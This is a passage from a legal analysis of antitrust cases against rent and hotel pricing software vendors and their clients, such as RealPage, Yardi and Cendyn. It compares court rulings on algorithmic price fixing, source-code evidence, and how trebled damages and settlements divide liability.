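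The landlords also did not have to join a conspiracy together. In *United States v. Masonite* (1942), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among companies that had each signed a separate contract with the same partner and learned only later that their contracts were part of a larger arrangement.

### Why the students lost

The landlords' power to refuse a price did not save them from the inference of an agreement, but it affected the rule that Crenshaw applied. The tenants themselves alleged that landlords rejected 10–20% of recommended prices. They did not say when each landlord had joined, and they described no direct communication among landlords and no way of punishing one that charged less. Crenshaw added that courts hesitate to condemn a new way of doing business before economists have studied it. He therefore declined to apply the per se rule at this stage and turned to the rule of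 reason. (The Justice Department later quoted emails and chats in which landlords told each other their plans, which would have met one of his objections.)

Under the rule of reason, the Middle District of Tennessee required each group of plaintiffs to define a market and to show either that prices in it had risen above the competitive level or that the defendants had the power to raise them. The tenants proposed 45 metropolitan areas and estimated that RealPage priced between 25% and 53% of apartments in 33 of them. To reach these figures, they took the share of owners and managers who used any pricing software and assumed that RealPage supplied two thirds of them. They based this assumption on an ambiguous remark by RealPage's chief executive in 2017. Judge Crenshaw allowed them to rely on it until discovery could produce better figures. The Justice Department's later estimates for YieldStar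 and AIRM are in the lower half of the tenants' range.

The landlords cited some offsetting benefits, such as less manual research and fewer tenants moving out at the same time. Crenshaw answered that these helped landlords, while courts applying the rule of reason look for benefits to the market. He also noted the tenants' allegation that AvalonBay, another RealPage client, had kept competitors' confidential data out of its recommended prices. If so, RealPage could have sold the service without pooling that data.

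The students alleged the same pooling and even closer adherence to RealPage's prices. A former Greystar employee reported accepting 98–99% of them. But the students proposed a national market while also saying that students must live near their campus. As an alternative, they listed 27 towns and cities, including San Antonio, where two of the campuses are fifteen miles apart. Their lawyer conceded that they had no allegations about market power in any particular one. As evidence of harm, they compared rents in four college towns in August 2023 and found that the defendants charged 10.9% more. Crenshaw thought a single month in four towns was far too little to support claims of a 13-year nationwide conspiracy.

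Under the per se rule, the students would not have had to define a market or measure the harm, so the choice of rule decided their case. The court declined to apply that rule partly because landlords could reject RealPage's prices, though the students alleged that landlords hardly ever did.

The landlords also argued that, because they sometimes rejected RealPage's recommendations, a given tenant might have paid a price that RealPage never recommended, and so might have suffered no harm. Crenshaw called it a baseless assumption that such a price would be competitive. In the example of the two landlords on one street, a landlord that overrides a recommended rent of 50 and charges 47.50 still charges far more than the competitive rent of 33.33.

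### The per se rule in Seattle

A year later, another federal judge applied the per se rule to very similar allegations. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.*, tenants sued Yardi and ten landlords in the Western District of Washington, alleging that since 2011 the landlords had given Yardi confidential data to use in pricing one another's apartments. On 4 December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case.

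Lasnik adopted Crenshaw's reasoning about the data, but he also found a simpler way to infer an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), film distributors had received a letter inviting them all to join a plan to raise cinema prices. Each knew that the others had been invited and that the plan would fail unless they joined, and each went along with it. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, even if the distributors had never discussed the plan with each other. Lasnik thought Yardi's advertising could be a similar invitation, which landlords accepted by signing up. The advertising allegedly promised higher rents than a competitive market would allow, and existing clients publicly praised the results.

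The comparison somewhat overstates the tenants' case. A distributor knew exactly who else had the letter, while a landlord that reads an advertisement may have little idea which of its neighbours will respond. Promises to beat the market are also ordinary sales talk. But the tenants also alleged that the landlords understood that the system depended on everyone supplying data and using the prices.

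The landlords replied that they had never agreed to follow Yardi's prices. Accepting this would have required the Western District of Washington to assume that the landlords had handed over sensitive data and paid for prices they didn't intend to charge. Judge Lasnik left them free to prove later that they had supplied no confidential data, or had ignored the recommendations so often that a conspiracy was unlikely. He also considered the discounts that two tenants had negotiated irrelevant, because a landlord can reach a recommended price by asking for more and then discounting.

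Lasnik "respectfully" disagreed with Crenshaw about which rule to apply. In his view, Crenshaw had found an agreement plausible but then treated the weak evidence for it as a reason to apply the rule of reason. Lasnik thought that only the kind of agreement should matter. If the tenants had plausibly alleged price fixing among competitors, the per se rule applied, however hard the price fixing might be to prove. He also thought the software's novelty didn't justify caution, since the Supreme Court had said in 1940 that the machinery of a price-fixing scheme is immaterial.

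Lasnik's argument is stronger if the landlords agreed on prices, but it is less clear that Crenshaw had found such an agreement. When he chose the rule, he described "some level" of conspiracy to contribute data and use it in calculating rents, and exchanging data is not illegal per se. The judges may have disagreed less about the rule than about what the landlords had agreed to do.

### Licences without pooling in Las Vegas

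The Las Vegas hotel case involved no pooling. Guests sued Cendyn and five hotel operators in Nevada, where Judge Miranda Du dismissed their claims in two stages. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), she first rejected the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, then the alternative claim that their separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The guests appealed against both decisions but abandoned the first claim before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

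The appeal was therefore only about the licences. Judge Carlos Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, set out what the guests had alleged. The hotels had adopted the software one by one, starting with Caesars in 2004 and ending by 2014. Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, recommended room prices at least daily and could upload them automatically. Staff needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of its recommendations. A companion program, RevCaster, added competitors' public rates. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another hotel's rooms. Crenshaw had relied on the absence of that allegation in 2023, when the landlords in Tennessee cited Du's first ruling to support their case.

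Bea accepted that a licence is an agreement and that it restrains both sides, because the hotel must pay and Cendyn must supply the software. But Section 1 requires a restraint in the market the plaintiffs complain about, which here was the market for rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The licences left each hotel free to set its own prices and did not change its incentives to compete. The guests argued that a contract followed by higher prices was enough to require a full inquiry under the rule of reason. Bea held that they first had to show that the contract caused a restraint on competition for guests. On 15 August 2025 he found no such causal link, so he did not decide which of the two rules applied.

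The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, objected to that requirement in a brief asking the full court to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The objection has some economic support. In Harrington's model, a vendor that sells its program separately to each firm can leave the average customer worse off without any agreement among the firms, and under Bea's reasoning those customers may well have no claim. But the guests' own rule would have gone too far in the other direction. It could have exposed any supplier with several clients in one town to a full antitrust case because its clients' prices rose.

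The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case in April 2026 left the ruling in force but did not endorse it.

### Fourteen years and a 90% acceptance rate in Atlantic City

Three months later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a case against the same vendor, over the same three products, with Caesars again among the defendants. Guests of Atlantic City hotels alleged that the hotels had conspired with each other through Cendyn to fix room prices since at least June 2018. The trial judge, Karen Williams, had dismissed the case because she saw no agreement among the hotels themselves.

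One of her reasons was that the hotels had signed up at different times between 2004 and 2018. The hotels cited an earlier decision in which the appeals court had refused to treat lenders' decisions about one company's credit, spread over eighteen months, as parallel conduct. The judges answered that some of those lenders had refused the company credit, some had cut it and some had raised it, while the hotels had all kept using Cendyn's software to set their prices throughout the period of the lawsuit. The guests did not claim that the conspiracy began when the first hotel bought a licence. The judges added that software that learns from data may become useful for collusion only after enough competitors supply theirs.

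This answer is reasonable, since a cartel can form among companies that have bought from the same supplier for years, but it does not explain when a hotel that signed up in 2004 joined the cartel, or how it learned that its licence had become part of one. The guests answered that Cendyn had told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, its prices would be based on one another's current data and would be higher than any hotel could achieve alone.

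The Third Circuit also relied on the hotels' occupancy and prices. Between 2017 and 2019 their occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The Atlantic City casinos had for years sold rooms cheaply to attract gamblers, so they had less reason than an ordinary hotel to accept fewer guests at higher prices. The judges thought that a casino with emptying rooms would cut its rates unless it was confident that its competitors would not, and they could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' behavior.

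There is at least one explanation other than collusion. According to the Las Vegas complaint, GuestRev sets a price for each guest, and a casino with such a program might discover that some guests gamble too little to justify a cheap room. The judges cited state reports showing that gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Those figures fit a change in the casinos' business as well as they fit collusion. The guests who sued did not have to rule out this explanation in a complaint, but they will have to address it later.

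Everyone agreed that the hotels had the final say over their prices. But the guests alleged that Cendyn made its recommendations hard to override. They said that only certain employees could do so, that Cendyn told them to do so only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and that it scored each hotel on how often it overrode a price. The Third Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Masonite* that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always keep to them, and did not rest its answer on the obstacles to overriding. How often the hotels departed from the recommended prices still mattered as evidence. Guests whose hotels routinely departed from them might well have no case, while an acceptance rate of 90% supported the inference that the hotels had agreed to follow them.

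Discovery may undermine that figure. In the Las Vegas case, it came from Cendyn's marketing and was an average across all its clients, so it may not describe any one hotel. As with RealPage's figures, its significance also depends heavily on what the company counted as acceptance.

Williams had also found no adequate allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The appeals court disagreed, reading the complaint to allege that every hotel knew its prices came from all the hotels' current confidential data, and knew that the others knew it too. Requiring the guests to say how the algorithm combined the data would have meant making them explain a secret program before Cendyn had to show it to them. The judges also gave weight to the fact that a Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". They treated the alleged scheme as price fixing among competitors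 and so did not analyze the market, although they did not explicitly say that the per se rule would govern the rest of the case.

### Whether the two appeals courts disagree

The rulings differ on each of the points that decided them:

| Ruling | What joined the competitors | Could they refuse a price? | Pooling alleged? | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle District of Tennessee, apartments | Knowing contribution of data, change of pricing policy | Yes, and this counted against the per se rule | Yes | Rule of reason | Case continued |
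| Middle District of Tennessee, student housing | Much the same | Yes, with the same effect | Yes | Rule of reason | Dismissed for lack of a market and of harm |
| Western District of Washington | Invitation and acceptance, or data and pricing policy | Yes, but no excuse | Yes | Per se | Case continued |
| Bea | Nothing, once the guests dropped that claim | Yes | No | Neither | Dismissed |
| Third Circuit | Continued use of the software, data, prices kept up | Yes, but no excuse | Yes | Treated as price fixing | Case continued |

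Formally, the two hotel cases do not conflict. The Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with each other, which was the only claim the Atlantic City guests made. Bea wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed with each other to follow a third party's prices, which is close to what the Atlantic City guests alleged. The Third Circuit relied so heavily on pooled data that the Las Vegas complaint might have failed there too.

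The Third Circuit's disagreement is with Du rather than with the Ninth Circuit. Williams had found the Atlantic City complaint substantially similar to the one Du dismissed, and had adopted Du's reasoning that there was no rim connecting the hotels without an exchange of confidential data. The Third Circuit rejected that result for the Atlantic City guests. The Ninth Circuit never reviewed Du's ruling on this point because the guests in her case had dropped the claim, so nobody knows how much evidence of a rim it would require. The Atlantic City opinion mentions the Ninth Circuit's ruling only in a footnote on the history of Du's case and does not discuss its reasoning.

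The two groups of guests gave conflicting accounts of whether Cendyn's GuestRev software used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms. That difference was the main reason the courts ruled differently, and each court had to accept the complaint before it as true. Unless Cendyn ran the software differently in the two cities, one of the complaints is wrong about this. Discovery in the New Jersey case should resolve the question.

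The Las Vegas ruling is less of a problem for tenants than for hotel guests, because tenants have alleged pooling from the start. It is a greater obstacle to the Justice Department's theory that RealPage's many licences together harmed competition, even without an agreement among landlords. But a licence arguably restrains competition by its own terms if it lets the vendor use one landlord's confidential information in pricing for neighbouring landlords. Bea found no such term in Cendyn's licences.

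### Rivals with the same spreadsheet

Defendants in these cases often argue that they did nothing a spreadsheet could not do. Yardi and its landlords said the software automated work a landlord could do with "pen and paper (or a calculator or spreadsheet)". The Western District of Washington replied that this contradicted the complaint, since a landlord's own spreadsheet does not contain its competitors' confidential rents. The International Center for Law & Economics made the broader point to the Third Circuit, giving the examples of gas stations that use the same Excel formulas, retailers that use the same market survey, and manufacturers that use the same program to forecast demand.

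The court agreed that such companies should not become conspirators merely by buying the same tool. Besides the pooled data and the hotels' confidence in one another, it distinguished Cendyn's software by the allegations that the prices took effect automatically and that the software coordinated most of the market.

The example of the two landlords on one street shows which of these facts matters. Suppose both use a spreadsheet that calculates the best rent as (100 + the neighbour's rent)/4. If they start at 50, it recommends 37.50, then 34.38, and their rents soon reach the competitive level of 33.33. Now suppose the spreadsheet leaves out the neighbour's rent, underestimates how many tenants a higher rent would drive away, and recommends 50 to both. The landlords have not shared information or made an agreement, so on the reasoning of these rulings the tenants would probably have no claim.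 If the landlords instead meet and promise each other to charge whatever the spreadsheet recommends, that is price fixing, even though they share no confidential data.

An agreement among landlords on prices is illegal even if they don't pool their data. Pooling matters mainly as evidence that the agreement exists. Sharing a spreadsheet or an algorithm does not, without other evidence, show that landlords agreed on prices.

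The other two examples help the defendants less than the gas stations do. A market survey may be an exchange of confidential information, depending on what the surveyor asks and how much detail it passes on. RealPage's telephone survey of landlords is an example. LRO, the RealPage product that most resembles a spreadsheet, is the one the ECI executive praised for helping competitors work together.

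### Which defendants stay in the case

A complaint against one vendor and dozens of landlords can be sufficient against some defendants and not others. In the Yardi case, the landlords objected that the tenants had accused them as a group. The Western District of Washington found the allegations sufficient because the tenants had named each landlord, given the year it began using the software, and alleged that all the landlords had done the same thing. Each landlord therefore has good reason to show that it did something different.

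A landlord could best distinguish its case by showing that its contract did not require it to pool data. In Tennessee, the tenants withdrew their allegation that one landlord, AIR Communities, had to share its confidential data under its contract with RealPage. A landlord in that position can say that it never agreed to the data pooling that Crenshaw found most persuasive. RealPage cannot use this defence, because it still has contracts with all the other landlords. A court could therefore consistently dismiss the claims against that landlord but let the tenants pursue RealPage for conspiring with the remaining landlords.

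A defendant is not always dropped from a case because its results differ from those of the other defendants. Hard Rock's hotel in Atlantic City opened only in 2018, its occupancy mostly rose, and its prices showed no clear trend, yet it remained a defendant alongside hotels whose occupancy fell as their prices rose. In Tennessee, the claims also extended to the software vendor's owner, Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm that had bought RealPage for $10.2 billion in December 2020. The Middle District of Tennessee's *In re RealPage* omnibus order denied the firm's motions to dismiss both complaints.

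### Knowing about a rule and staying silent

European law can hold a company responsible for doing less. In *Eturas*, decided in January 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered travel agencies in Lithuania that used the same online booking system. In August 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through the system's mailbox, announcing a 3% cap on discounts for online bookings, and then changed the software to apply it. An agency could still give a larger discount, but this took extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority held 30 agencies responsible, along with Eturas, the system's owner. Some of the agencies said they had never read the message.

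The European rules cover agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, even if it had done nothing in response. The agency could rebut that presumption by objecting openly, reporting the cap to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. But proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency knew of it.

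This resembles American law in some respects. In *Interstate Circuit*, too, companies joined a plan by accepting an invitation that they knew others had received. Cendyn's override permissions resemble the extra steps in the booking system, and under both American and European law a company that regularly ignores the common price has a good defence. The main difference is the burden of proof. An American tenant who gets past a motion to dismiss must still produce evidence that tends to exclude independent action by each landlord, while a European travel agency that knew about the cap has to explain why it said nothing.

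A landlord's liability would then depend largely on what it knew. The agencies in *Eturas* had a message that stated the rule in figures. RealPage's clients knew that its software used their competitors' data, but they did not necessarily know how it limited price cuts. The landlord that complained in June 2023 that something in the model must be broken had evidently never heard of revenue protection, so under *Eturas* nobody could have presumed that it accepted that rule. RealPage then explained the rule. A European landlord that received such an explanation, and understood that its competitors' software worked the same way, would have been wise to object in writing.

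## What courts found when they looked beyond the allegations

Establishing what a landlord understood about its software requires evidence, and few of the lawsuits have gone far enough for a judge to examine any. Two exceptions are class actions over Yardi's program Revenue IQ, one in California and one in Washington State. In both, Yardi gave the tenants its source code and asked for summary judgment.

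Summary judgment is a ruling before trial on the evidence the parties submit, including documents, sworn statements and expert reports. The judge doesn't decide whom to believe, and draws reasonable inferences in favour of the side opposing summary judgment. If a reasonable jury could find for that side, the case continues. Tenants alleging price fixing must also offer evidence against the possibility that each landlord acted alone, a harder test that the landlords in Tennessee had wanted applied at the outset.

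### The California case

Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney sued Yardi and five property companies in Alameda County in February 2024. They alleged a "give to get" deal, in which each landlord supplied confidential leasing data knowing that Yardi's program would use it to calculate competitors' rents. Judge Michael Markman let the complaint go forward. The parties then agreed to address first whether and how Yardi's software used one client's data in recommending rents to another. Yardi produced the code for Revenue IQ and moved for summary judgment with two of the landlords, Manco Abbott and Balaciano Group.

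Markman granted the motion on 6 October 2025, in an order that accompanies the Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment*. According to Inside Class Actions' *California court rejects first algorithmic price fixing case to reach summary judgment* (2025), it was the first summary judgment ruling on a theory of price fixing by algorithm. The article dates the ruling to 20 October, the day the clerk served the judgment.

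The order describes a program that leaves more to the landlord than RealPage's does. The landlord enters its own rents and leases and typically picks three to five comparable buildings for each type of unit, and Revenue IQ doesn't choose or suggest any. Rents for the comparables can come from two Yardi databases. Yardi gathers some of those rents by having agents call landlords and pretend to be looking for an apartment. The defendants' expert testified that the program doesn't use other clients' confidential rents to propose a price, and Markman concluded that it could not. He didn't mention any expert for the tenants who read the code differently.

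The tenants instead pointed to two places where the callers' rents could affect a recommendation: the list of comparables, and an optional rule that predicts how many of a building's units will be available in 30 days. According to Markman, this rule adjusts the building's own records for the season, using national coefficients calculated from data that include prices.

Markman did not treat the 30-day rule as sharing, which is defensible because a nationwide seasonal adjustment reveals nothing about a neighboring building. But he described the coefficients as part of "aggregated system data" without tracing their source, so there is some doubt about how completely the program excludes what its clients enter. RealPage also fitted its models to national data, but AIRM used nearby competitors' leases as well.

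On the comparables, Markman relied on how Yardi had obtained the rents, which was through callers posing as prospective renters. He accepted the tenants' point that a rent can be both public and commercially sensitive. But a landlord that quotes a rent to a supposed tenant has not agreed to share it with competitors, and this seemed to Markman the exact opposite of "give to get". It is a little odd that the deception helped the defendants, since a competitor's rent affects the recommended price in the same way whether the competitor volunteered it or was tricked into revealing it. The law treats the two differently because it forbids agreements, and the deceived landlord hadn't made one.

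### Why the landlords won too

Every claim in the case depended on an agreement about prices. With no evidence of shared data left, Markman saw nothing connecting the landlords to one another, and so no agreement among them to form the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, offered the tenants another route. It makes a price-fixing agreement between a supplier and its customer illegal per se, whereas federal courts would apply the rule of reason. The tenants might therefore have won without proving that the landlords agreed with one another, if they had shown that a landlord agreed with Yardi to charge Yardi's prices. The only agreement anyone identified was the software licence. Markman agreed with Judge Bea's reasoning in the Las Vegas hotel case that a contract to receive recommendations does not restrain the customer's freedom to set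 its own price.

Faced with the code, the tenants argued instead that it didn't matter what data the program used, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm to beat the market. They were right that price fixing does not require pooled data. Markman cited Bea's example of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in which competing hotels all agree to follow a vendor's non-binding recommendations. But he found no evidence of such an agreement among the landlords. He contrasted their separate licences with the shared market reports in a case about pork processors. Those reports opened with a list of the participants, so each processor knew who else was taking part.

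Markman added that the new theory would probably fall under the rule of reason. The tenants would then have had to show market power across all of California's rental housing, the market their proposed class implied, which he expected to be exceptionally difficult. He did not base his decision on this.

The judge's ruling on the invitation theory is less secure than his ruling on the data. The first phase of discovery was about what the software did with clients' records. Evidence of an invitation and its acceptance would more likely be in sales calls, emails, and testimony from landlords' staff about what they knew of other landlords' plans. But the tenants were in a weak position to object when the data claim failed, because they had agreed to take the data question first and their complaint had put shared data at the centre of the scheme.

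Yardi (2025) called the result "a complete victory on the merits" and said it had proved that its software cannot be used for unlawful price fixing. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Revenue IQ does not use one client's confidential rents to price another client's apartments. Landlords could still agree among themselves to charge whatever the software recommends. The trade publication Multifamily Dive mentioned no appeal when it recounted the ruling in March 2026.

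### The same defence in Seattle

Yardi next tried its defence in *Duffy v. Yardi*, the Seattle case in which Judge Lasnik had applied the per se rule to the tenants' allegations in 2024. In November 2025 it told the court that the code it had turned over showed that the software did not rely on confidential competitor data, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. FPI Management, a landlord sued in both cases, had already agreed to pay $2.8 million to leave the Seattle suit. Law360 reported that deal a week before Markman's order.

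The Seattle tenants asked for more evidence before the judge ruled. Yardi replied that they hadn't identified what other materials they might want (Dixon, 2026, *Yardi Urges No More Discovery In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*). A few days later, the tenants said they wanted to know how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case*), which the software's code would not show.

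On 30 March 2026, while Yardi's motion was pending, Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state property managers, including Envolve Communities, Grubb Properties and Walton Communities, for lack of personal jurisdiction, a ground unrelated to software. Personal jurisdiction is a court's authority over a particular defendant, and for an out-of-state company it generally requires conduct aimed at the state where the court sits. According to MLex's *Landlords outside Wash. state freed from US rent price-fixing case* (2026), Lasnik reasoned that the tenants had alleged nothing to suggest that these companies had targeted Washington's housing market. A nationwide conspiracy might have affected rents there, but he wrote that such effects were "certainly not" the managers' goal.

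The dismissal leaves open whether the ten managers fixed prices anywhere else. Yardi, the software vendor, remained in the case along with defendants that have operations in Washington, while landlords that operate only in other states could leave. Tenants who allege one nationwide scheme may therefore be able to sue the vendor in a single court but have to sue the landlords in courts across the country. Lasnik's reasoning also hints at a weakness in the theory of a single national conspiracy, since a landlord in Georgia has little to gain from higher rents in Seattle.

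On 13 October 2026 the court denied most of Yardi's motion for summary judgment and allowed the tenants to seek evidence from the landlords. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* says the ruling allows more fact-finding before the court definitively resolves the arguments. Multifamily Dive reports that the tenants can now examine the landlords' records. The tenants have not proved a conspiracy or shown that Yardi's code works differently from the way Markman described it.

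The defence that ended the California case has so far mostly failed to end the federal one. The complaints were similar, and Yardi says they make the same claims. But the California parties had agreed to test the use of data first, and Markman ruled only on the evidence from that phase. The Seattle tenants will also get to examine the landlords' side.

The judges may also disagree about how much depends on pooling. In 2024, Lasnik accepted that landlords could have joined a conspiracy by responding to Yardi's advertising. Markman read that ruling as resting partly on an alleged agreement among the landlords to supply their data, and he said evidence of such an agreement was missing. If responding to Yardi's invitation isn't enough without pooling, how Yardi's code handles data could still decide much of the Seattle case. Otherwise, the important evidence will be what the landlords knew about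 one another when they signed up. The tenants also allege that landlords discussed pricing directly with competitors through market surveys, and evidence of those conversations would most likely be in the landlords' records.

### What an expert can learn from source code

Much of the case law depends on which figures go into a recommended price, and an expert with the source code can trace them. An inspection could settle, for example, whether Cendyn's software pooled the hotels' data. It would have helped RealPage less, because earlier versions of its software did use competitors' data.

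Code is incomplete evidence even about what data a program uses. A program may contain an instruction to read a competitor's rent from a database without showing how the rent got there. Markman learned about Yardi's callers from documents and testimony. A vendor may also calculate coefficients with one program and store only the results in another, so an expert who reads the pricing program sees the coefficients but not the leases used to calculate them. The Seattle tenants allege a scheme that began in 2011, and the current code may be a poor guide to what the program did then.

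An expert also cannot always tell from code why a program recommends a high rent. If a program recommends the cartel rent because it underestimates how many tenants an increase would drive away, the expert can find the wrong number in the code. The tenants would need emails and testimony from the vendor to find out whether an analyst made a mistake or an executive wanted the number there.

Source code is least informative about the landlords. It doesn't show what a salesperson promised them, whether they knew that their neighbours used the same program, or whether they charged the recommended rents. The strongest evidence against RealPage's clients came from a user-group chat and emails between competitors, which an inspection of YieldStar would not have uncovered. It is easier to check whether a landlord followed the daily recommendations, by comparing them with the rents on its leases,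 but this requires the records that the Seattle tenants have only now won permission to seek.

Reviewing a program's code can clear many defendants at once, but it can't establish which of them are liable. If the program uses no competitor's confidential data, a claim that the landlords pooled such data fails against the vendor and every landlord, as it did in Alameda County. If the program does use such data, the vendor that wrote it can hardly deny knowing. Each landlord can still argue that it didn't know or that it ignored the recommendations, and the tenants have to rebut each landlord separately.

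A vendor that doesn't pool data therefore has good reason to produce its code early, which also spares its clients a search of their emails. Markman praised Yardi's "forthright" decision to produce its code. Yardi's lawyers call his ruling the first to reject such claims by looking at the source code itself (Koenig, 2025, *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit*). Other vendors will probably try the same approach, but the October ruling in Seattle suggests it won't always keep tenants from obtaining landlords' files.

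### No verdict so far

No rent-software case has reached a verdict, so no jury has decided whether landlords that used the same program agreed on prices. The tenants' main class action against RealPage and its clients ended in settlements. The court dismissed the claims against the settling defendants with prejudice, so the class cannot bring them again. A legal expert told Strupp that this did not necessarily end the legal dispute over algorithmic pricing.

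A jury was due to hear the District of Columbia's suit against RealPage and several landlords on 29 March 2027, but the judge has vacated that date, Law360 reports. Any trial would also be narrower than it might have been. In July 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of the District, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could still seek fines and injunctions over the alleged price fixing, but that the tenants' settlements barred them from pursuing claims on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

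Other state cases are at earlier stages. A court rejected RealPage's attempt to have Oregon's case thrown out, as Nguyen (2026) announced in October in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move*. In New Jersey, where the state has sued RealPage and a dozen landlords, a magistrate judge postponed even the initial scheduling conference in June and told the parties to make a good-faith effort to narrow their differences, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Orders RealPage Parties To Renew Discovery Talks*. In September, Multifamily Dive reported that RealPage and two landlords were relying on the company's settlement with the Justice Department as a defense against the states' suits. The states deny that the settlement resolved their claims. Tenants are also still filing new cases. In August 2026, Multifamily Dive reported that a former tenant of UDR,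 a large landlord, had filed a proposed class action in San Diego over UDR's use of RealPage's software.

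## Who paid, and how antitrust law divides the bill

No jury has decided a rent-software case, so landlords have so far paid only through settlements. How much a landlord will pay to settle depends on how much it would owe if it lost. Under antitrust law, that amount depends little on the landlord's own share of the harm, so a company that priced a few thousand apartments can owe as much as one that priced hundreds of thousands.

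### What a losing defendant would owe

Section 4 of the federal Clayton Act of 1914 lets people injured in their business or property by an antitrust violation recover three times their damages, plus legal fees. A tenant's damages are the overcharge, the difference between the rent she paid and the rent she would have paid in a competitive market. The usual justification for trebling is that cartels are secret and many escape detection. A cartel that had to return only the overcharge when caught would still profit on average.

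The members of a conspiracy also bear joint and several liability, which means that the tenants can collect the whole trebled amount from any one of them. The tenants can't collect it twice, but they don't have to divide it fairly among the members. RealPage, the software vendor, received no rent, but if a jury found that it had conspired with its clients, it would owe damages on the rents of every landlord in the conspiracy, including landlords that the tenants never sued. For example, Robins Kaplan, one of the tenants' law firms, doesn't include LivCor in the list of defendants on its page *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. If a jury decided that LivCor had taken part, the remaining defendants could still have to pay for the overcharge in LivCor's buildings.

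How much a landlord owes therefore depends on how broad a conspiracy the jury finds. If the jury found separate agreements in Atlanta and Seattle rather than one national agreement, a landlord with buildings only in Atlanta would owe nothing for rents in Seattle.

Federal antitrust law gives a defendant that pays more than its share of the damages no right to recover the excess from the others. Lawyers call that right contribution, and it exists in many other kinds of lawsuit. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a buyer of concrete had accused Texas Industries of fixing prices in the New Orleans area, and the company tried to make its supposed co-conspirators pay part of any damages. The Supreme Court refused because the antitrust statutes did not mention contribution and the justices thought Congress should decide whether to add it. It seems unfair for one conspirator to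 pay the whole bill, but a company that might have to do so has more reason to stay out of a cartel.

If some defendants settle before trial, the court subtracts their payments from what the others owe. Federal appeals courts, including the Fourth Circuit in *Burlington Industries v. Milliken* (1982), do this after trebling the damages, which leaves the remaining defendants owing much more than if the payments were subtracted first.

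### A hypothetical $500 million overcharge

Suppose a jury finds that a vendor and its clients overcharged tenants by $500 million. (The numbers in this example are invented, although the settlement total is close to the real one.) Antitrust law triples that to $1.5 billion. If all but one of the defendants have already settled, for a total of $360 million, the last defendant owes the remaining $1.14 billion plus the tenants' legal fees.

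Suppose the last defendant is a landlord whose own tenants paid only 2% of the overcharge, or $10 million. The table compares what the landlord would owe under the present rule and under two alternatives.

| Rule | Calculation, in millions | Last defendant owes |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule: subtract settlements after trebling | 3 × $500 − $360 | $1.14 billion |
| Subtract settlements before trebling | 3 × ($500 − $360) | $420 million |
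| Each defendant pays only for its own tenants | 3 × $10 | $30 million |

Courts subtract settlements after trebling the damages, so each dollar that the tenants accept from one landlord takes one dollar off the judgment against the remaining defendants. If courts subtracted settlements before trebling, each dollar would take off three, and the tenants would have good reason to refuse any modest offer.

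Even if the landlord's lawyers think the tenants have only a one-in-ten chance of winning, going to trial has an expected cost of $114 million, compared with $3 million if the landlord were liable only to its own tenants. Even a landlord that is probably innocent could therefore sensibly settle for several times the harm to its own tenants. A small landlord would offer less, because it would go bankrupt long before it paid $1.14 billion and has no reason to settle for more than it could lose at trial. This limit gives less protection to a large landlord or a profitable vendor.

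Settlements do little to reduce what the remaining defendants may owe. Suppose that the first landlord to settle accounted for 20% of the overcharge, which is $300 million after trebling, and pays the tenants $50 million. The other defendants' potential bill falls by only $50 million, so they could have to cover the other $250 million. The landlord that settled may also promise to help the tenants prove their case. If help from all the settling landlords raises the tenants' chance of winning from 10% to 15%, the last defendant's expected cost at trial is $171 million, more than the $150 million it would have faced as the only defendant from the start.

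The tenants can therefore afford to offer a discount to the first landlords to settle, and each landlord has a reason to accept before its competitors do, even if it thinks it did nothing wrong.

AIR Communities may be an example. It had one of the better defences in the case once the tenants withdrew their allegation about data pooling, but Angeion Group lists it among the defendants that settled. Fear of an enormous judgment could explain that decision, but so could the prospect of several more years of legal fees. Under either explanation, a landlord's payment is weak evidence that it fixed prices.

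Defendants can soften these rules by contract. In a judgment-sharing agreement, they agree in advance to divide any judgment in fixed proportions, often by sales. A member that wants to settle separately may first have to persuade the plaintiffs to reduce their claim by its full share, so that the other members don't have to cover the difference. Defendants usually keep these agreements confidential. Since 2004, Congress has also made an exception for a company that confesses to a criminal cartel under the Justice Department's leniency programme and then cooperates with the victims, which owes only single damages on its own sales. The Department brought its rent case as a civil suit, so this exception does not appear to have applied there.

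### What the landlords paid the tenants

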